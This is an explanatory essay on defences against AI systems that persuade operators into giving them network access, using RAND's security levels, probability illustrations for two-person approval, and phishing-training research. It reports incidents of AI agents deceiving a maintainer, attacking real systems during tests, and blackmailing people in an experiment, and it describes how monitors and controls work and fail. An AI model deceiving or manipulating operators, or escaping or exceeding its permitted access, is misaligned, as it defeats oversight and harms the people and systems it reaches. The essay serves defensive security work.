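Nobody can tell in advance which operator would give in to a manipulative system, or when. Several people who lost AI-box games had been sure they would win, and Blake Lemoine had worked at Google for years before he began advocating for LaMDA. An organisation does better to assume that a system will eventually persuade somebody, and to make sure that no one person can connect it to a network. Security engineers already plan this way for dishonest employees and stolen passwords, and many of their measures should also work when a machine has deceived an honest employee.

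*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes how AI companies could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable governments. Protection against insiders begins at the third level, and RAND notes that it also hinders outsiders who pose as insiders. The report is about people stealing models, so it is not evidence that these measures would stop a model from persuading someone to give it network access. But a persuasive model, like many thieves, would need help from someone with access.

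### Taking the decision away from individuals

The most direct safeguard is to ensure that nobody who talks to the system can connect it to a network. This removes one of the five conditions for the scenario, that the system can reach a person who can grant access. The system could still persuade an operator, but the operator would have to persuade a colleague who had never spoken to it.

Steve broke a written protocol, so a written rule is not enough. RAND recommends enforcing security policies through software whenever feasible, instead of relying on staff to follow instructions. At RAND's third security level, USB ports do not work with unapproved devices. The fourth level bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the protected machines, and requires staff to remove the machines' cameras, speakers and wireless parts. At the fifth level, nobody may work with the system alone,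 whatever their rank. Any of these levels would have prevented Steve from plugging in his wife's laptop.

These restrictions slow work, because a researcher who needs a file moved has to wait for someone else to move it. They are most disruptive when something breaks. RAND's top level forbids connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical failure, which few companies would accept. But an emergency exception would let an operator make the connection under time pressure, when people are least likely to check whether it is necessary.

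Taking authority away from operators can also fail by moving the problem to whoever administers the locks and software. If one administrator can override those controls, a system needs to persuade only that person, directly or through a colleague.

### Requiring two people to agree

Two-person approval requires a second person to agree, so persuading one operator is not enough. RAND introduces it at the third security level for changes to sensitive code. Each full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly.

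At the fourth level, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before certain changes take effect, so that other people can see and block them. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. The wait would also give a persuaded operator time to reconsider, though the effects of persuasion can last much longer than a day.

How much a second approver helps depends on who is allowed to be one. Suppose an AI system has 20 operators and asks all of them to connect it to the network. Each would comply with probability *p* = 0.05, independently of the others except where noted in the table. These numbers are invented for illustration.

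| Who can connect the system | Formula | Chance that it gets connected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 20 | 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ | 64% |
| Any two of the 20 together | 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ − 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ | 26% |
| Two fixed people together | *p*² | 0.25% |
| Two fixed people whose decisions correlate at *ρ* = 0.3 | *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) | 1.7% |

If each of 20 people has an independent 5% chance of complying, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one complies. If network access requires two approvals, subtracting the 38% chance that exactly one person complies leaves a 26% chance that the system gets both. That is still high because any of the 190 possible pairs could approve the request. If the organisation names the two approvers in advance, only one pair can.

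Reducing the number of operators helps for the same reason. With five operators instead of 20, the chance of finding any two who comply falls from 26% to 2.3%. At its third level, RAND suggests that at most 50 people work with the weights directly on an isolated network and at most 20 be allowed to copy them. Its experts disagreed sharply about how far to limit access. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The illustration supports small numbers, but it does not account for the risk that a few overworked approvers will start approving requests out of habit.

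The last row of the table shows why the approvers must be independent. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely their decisions are related, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. At 0.3, once one approver has complied, the other complies with probability *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), which is about 34% instead of 5%. This makes a connection nearly seven times as likely. If the two always decided alike, the chance of a connection would be 5%, the same as with one approver.

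Approvers' decisions could be correlated because they work the same tiring shift, talk to the same system or answer to the same impatient manager. The most likely cause is probably that the second person takes the first one's word, as people in groups may have done when they let the robot into the Harvard dormitories. The second approver should therefore come from another team, not talk to the system, and judge the written request before hearing the first approver's opinion.

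The illustration also assumes that the system asks only once. If it could try the two fixed approvers every week, and each attempt had an independent 0.25% chance of success, its chance of succeeding at least once in a year would be about 12%. Each refusal should therefore be reported to someone who can stop further attempts.

### Checking identities and credentials

If an AI system poses as a colleague, the operator can check by contacting that colleague through a channel they already know, such as the number in the staff directory. A number or link in the message is useless for this, as is a video call that the supposed colleague has arranged. The check works because an impostor can control the message but usually not the established route to the real person. MGM's support team did not call a known number before resetting the password.

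With an isolated AI system, the separate channel must be one that the system cannot read or write to, so a directory on the same machine would not qualify. A call takes a few minutes and may mean questioning a senior manager's request, so managers have to make clear that they expect operators to call. The check fails if the real colleague has also been deceived, and it does not apply when the system makes the request openly as itself.

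Phishing-resistant credentials prevent unauthorized access even after an operator has been tricked into trusting a fake login page. The usual kind is a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity by answering a cryptographic challenge. The answer works only for the genuine page, so the operator has no reusable password or code to give away.

RAND recommends these keys, starting at its second level, for everyone who can reach the weights or the code that protects them. Staff would use the key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since they last used it. This would make it harder for an AI system to work unnoticed through an operator's account, if the key requires a physical touch.

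The keys are cheap, but people lose them, and the replacement process is the weak point. A help desk that registers a new key after a persuasive phone call has the same weakness as one that resets passwords. RAND's fifth level allows no recovery, so losing a key can mean losing data permanently. A key also doesn't stop an operator who deliberately uses their own key to connect the system, so preventing that still requires a second person.

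### Limiting what the system knows

A system also needs to know something about the person it is trying to influence. The organisation controls much of that information and can keep staff emails, personnel files and shift schedules off the isolated machine. Prometheus and the model in Anthropic's blackmail experiment both relied on this kind of information.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach to protecting AI companies' research methods. Its central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people or machines hold everything. The paper addresses leaks to rivals, not what a model learns about its operators. Still, the people consulted for it thought that even the least capable attackers could easily exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures, so an AI system would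 not need to be exceptionally capable to try the same.

Keeping operators' personal details from the system can make it less useful. A model that helps a team with its work may need the team's documents and messages, and removing every personal detail from them is slow. The protection is also incomplete, because operators may tell the system about themselves over months of conversation. It probably helps mainly by making impersonation and threats harder, since personal details made political arguments only slightly more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

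### Keeping and reading a record

An organisation can log every conversation between a system and its operators. RAND recommends logs that nobody can edit. At its fourth level, hardware enforces this by sending the logs over a one-way link to a separate network. A log does not remove any of the five conditions by itself, because an operator can act before anyone reads it, but it helps if somebody else reads it in time to intervene. Logging also makes a request for secrecy look absurd, since the operator knows that others can read the conversation.

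A record of an incident can exist without anyone noticing it. Anthropic (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. It found that set only in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation.

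People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes rejected the flags as false alarms. The environments then stayed in use longer than they should have. Automated monitors also have limits. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

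Operators who know that managers may read all their logged conversations with the system will probably confide less in it, which is useful. But if they expect the logs to be used against them, they may also hide a mistake or move the conversation somewhere that isn't logged.

### Supporting staff and making it safe to report

Some of the risk comes from grief, exhaustion or loneliness, which no technical control prevents. An employer can arrange shifts so that people do not work alone at night for weeks, and can let someone who is struggling hand over approval duties temporarily without losing pay or standing. These measures make operators less likely to come to trust the system, and less likely to act on that trust if they do. They require money and spare staff, and they fail if operators believe that admitting to a problem will end their careers.

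RAND asks companies to make it "very easy and blameless" to report a lost or stolen device. The same approach would help when someone makes a small concession to an AI system. Turning on the camera broke the protocol, which gave Steve a reason to keep quiet. If he could have reported it without fear of punishment, his colleagues might have stepped in before he brought the laptop. Blame-free reporting can let some careless people off lightly, but that seems acceptable if it means hearing about an attempt while it is still going on.

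Evidence from a large company suggests that staff will report suspicious messages if asked. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment in which more than 14,000 employees received simulated phishing emails. Their reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Employees kept reporting over long periods, and the company could handle the workload. A team of 20 has far fewer people to raise the alarm, but one report can still protect everyone else on the team.

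RAND combines reporting with closer scrutiny of employees. Its third level includes background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a reason to ask colleagues to speak up, but it is hard to know how many innocent employees behaved in the same way. At the fourth level, people with direct access enter a programme like the one the US runs for staff who handle nuclear weapons, with some monitoring of employees. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests, but says it is unclear how well these predict misconduct. The fifth level adds the only measure here aimed directly at coercion, which is personal protection for people who might face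 threats or extortion.

Screening and support can work against each other. An employer would want to hear from an operator who has just lost a partner, but that operator has good reason to fear the next screening. Keeping the people who offer help separate from those who decide on access might reduce this fear, though not remove it.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ordinary companies could probably run insider-threat programmes, but that the top two levels they propose would change how an organisation works, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication. An organisation worried mainly about persuasion could reasonably start with measures that are less disruptive than travel restrictions, which affect everyone's life. For example, it could require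 two people to approve network connections, a decision that rarely comes up.

### What staff training achieves

Training is meant to stop people from trusting deceptive messages. Companies spend a great deal on it, mostly to combat phishing emails, but the best recent evidence is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. The trial sent each of nearly 20,000 employees one simulated phishing email a month and randomly assigned them to five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page with either static advice or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, they saw only an error message.

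On average, employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the group without training. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. Employees also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

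Few employees studied the training pages. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Employees who avoided a month's email received no training that month, though many of them clicked on a later one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

Lain and colleagues had even found that this kind of training could make employees more susceptible to phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, examined which parts of the training work. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. The benefit may come mainly from being reminded that phishing exists.

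The case for training rests largely on earlier research. In laboratory experiments, people who practised on simulated attacks became better at recognising phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. An analysis of eight months of exercises at a company with 19,000 employees also found an improvement, although the company had not randomly assigned people to training. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. The training may not be the cause, because organisations that invest in it may also have better technical defences. In several interview studies, employees said they valued the exercises.

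Supporters can also argue that the San Diego trial mostly tested training that people ignored. In the interactive groups, employees who had completed a session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had not. This may be because more careful employees were more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. However, employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive session, so finishing one may have selected for careful people more strongly than clicking a button at the end of a page. The trial doesn't show whether better training would work if everyone completed it.

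Even if training has a real effect of this size, it would do little to protect an isolated system. Training in the San Diego trial reduced the odds of failure by about 10%. If it reduced each operator's chance of complying in the illustration by the same proportion, the chance that at least one of the 20 would comply would fall from 64% to about 60%. With two fixed, independent approvers, the chance that both would comply is 0.25%. The comparison is rough, because clicking a link is not the same as connecting a machine, but the gap between 60% and 0.25% is too large for that to matter much.

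Operators still need some training, so that they know to report a request for secrecy and know which number to call when a colleague's message seems odd. A small team could practise these steps together, which a hospital cannot easily do with 20,000 people. This training supports the other safeguards and does not depend on operators spotting every deception.

### What AISI and Anthropic changed in 2026

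After its agent tried to deceive a software maintainer in July, AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in its tests of hacking ability, and staff must now justify it. AISI admitted that the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models and that it had not reconsidered the decision quickly enough as models improved. Approval for network access should expire when the model changes, because the risk may no longer be acceptable.

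The unauthorised activity had continued for several days before general network monitoring detected it. AISI therefore committed to monitoring that is built for the tests and can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It also decided to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. An agent with a legitimate way to finish its task has less reason to look for access elsewhere. By 1 October AISI had made these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

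Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added an automated monitor that detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later checks, Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents.

The company also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. By default, these organisations should run their tests without internet access and verify this before each one begins. They should tell the model what it must not do, instead of merely telling it that it has no connection. In Anthropic's own incidents, that claim was false, and the models used it to justify treating real systems as simulated.

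Anthropic had begun some of its security work in April, before it discovered the incidents. It had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For this effort, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. But it had not thought to check for open connections in the tests that outside partners ran, which is where the incidents happened.

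Most of these changes limit what an agent can reach and would help against persuasion only indirectly. Blocking traffic by default is probably the most useful, because a persuaded operator would have to ask for an exception. Whether that stops the connection depends on who can grant the exception and whether that person has been talking to the same system.
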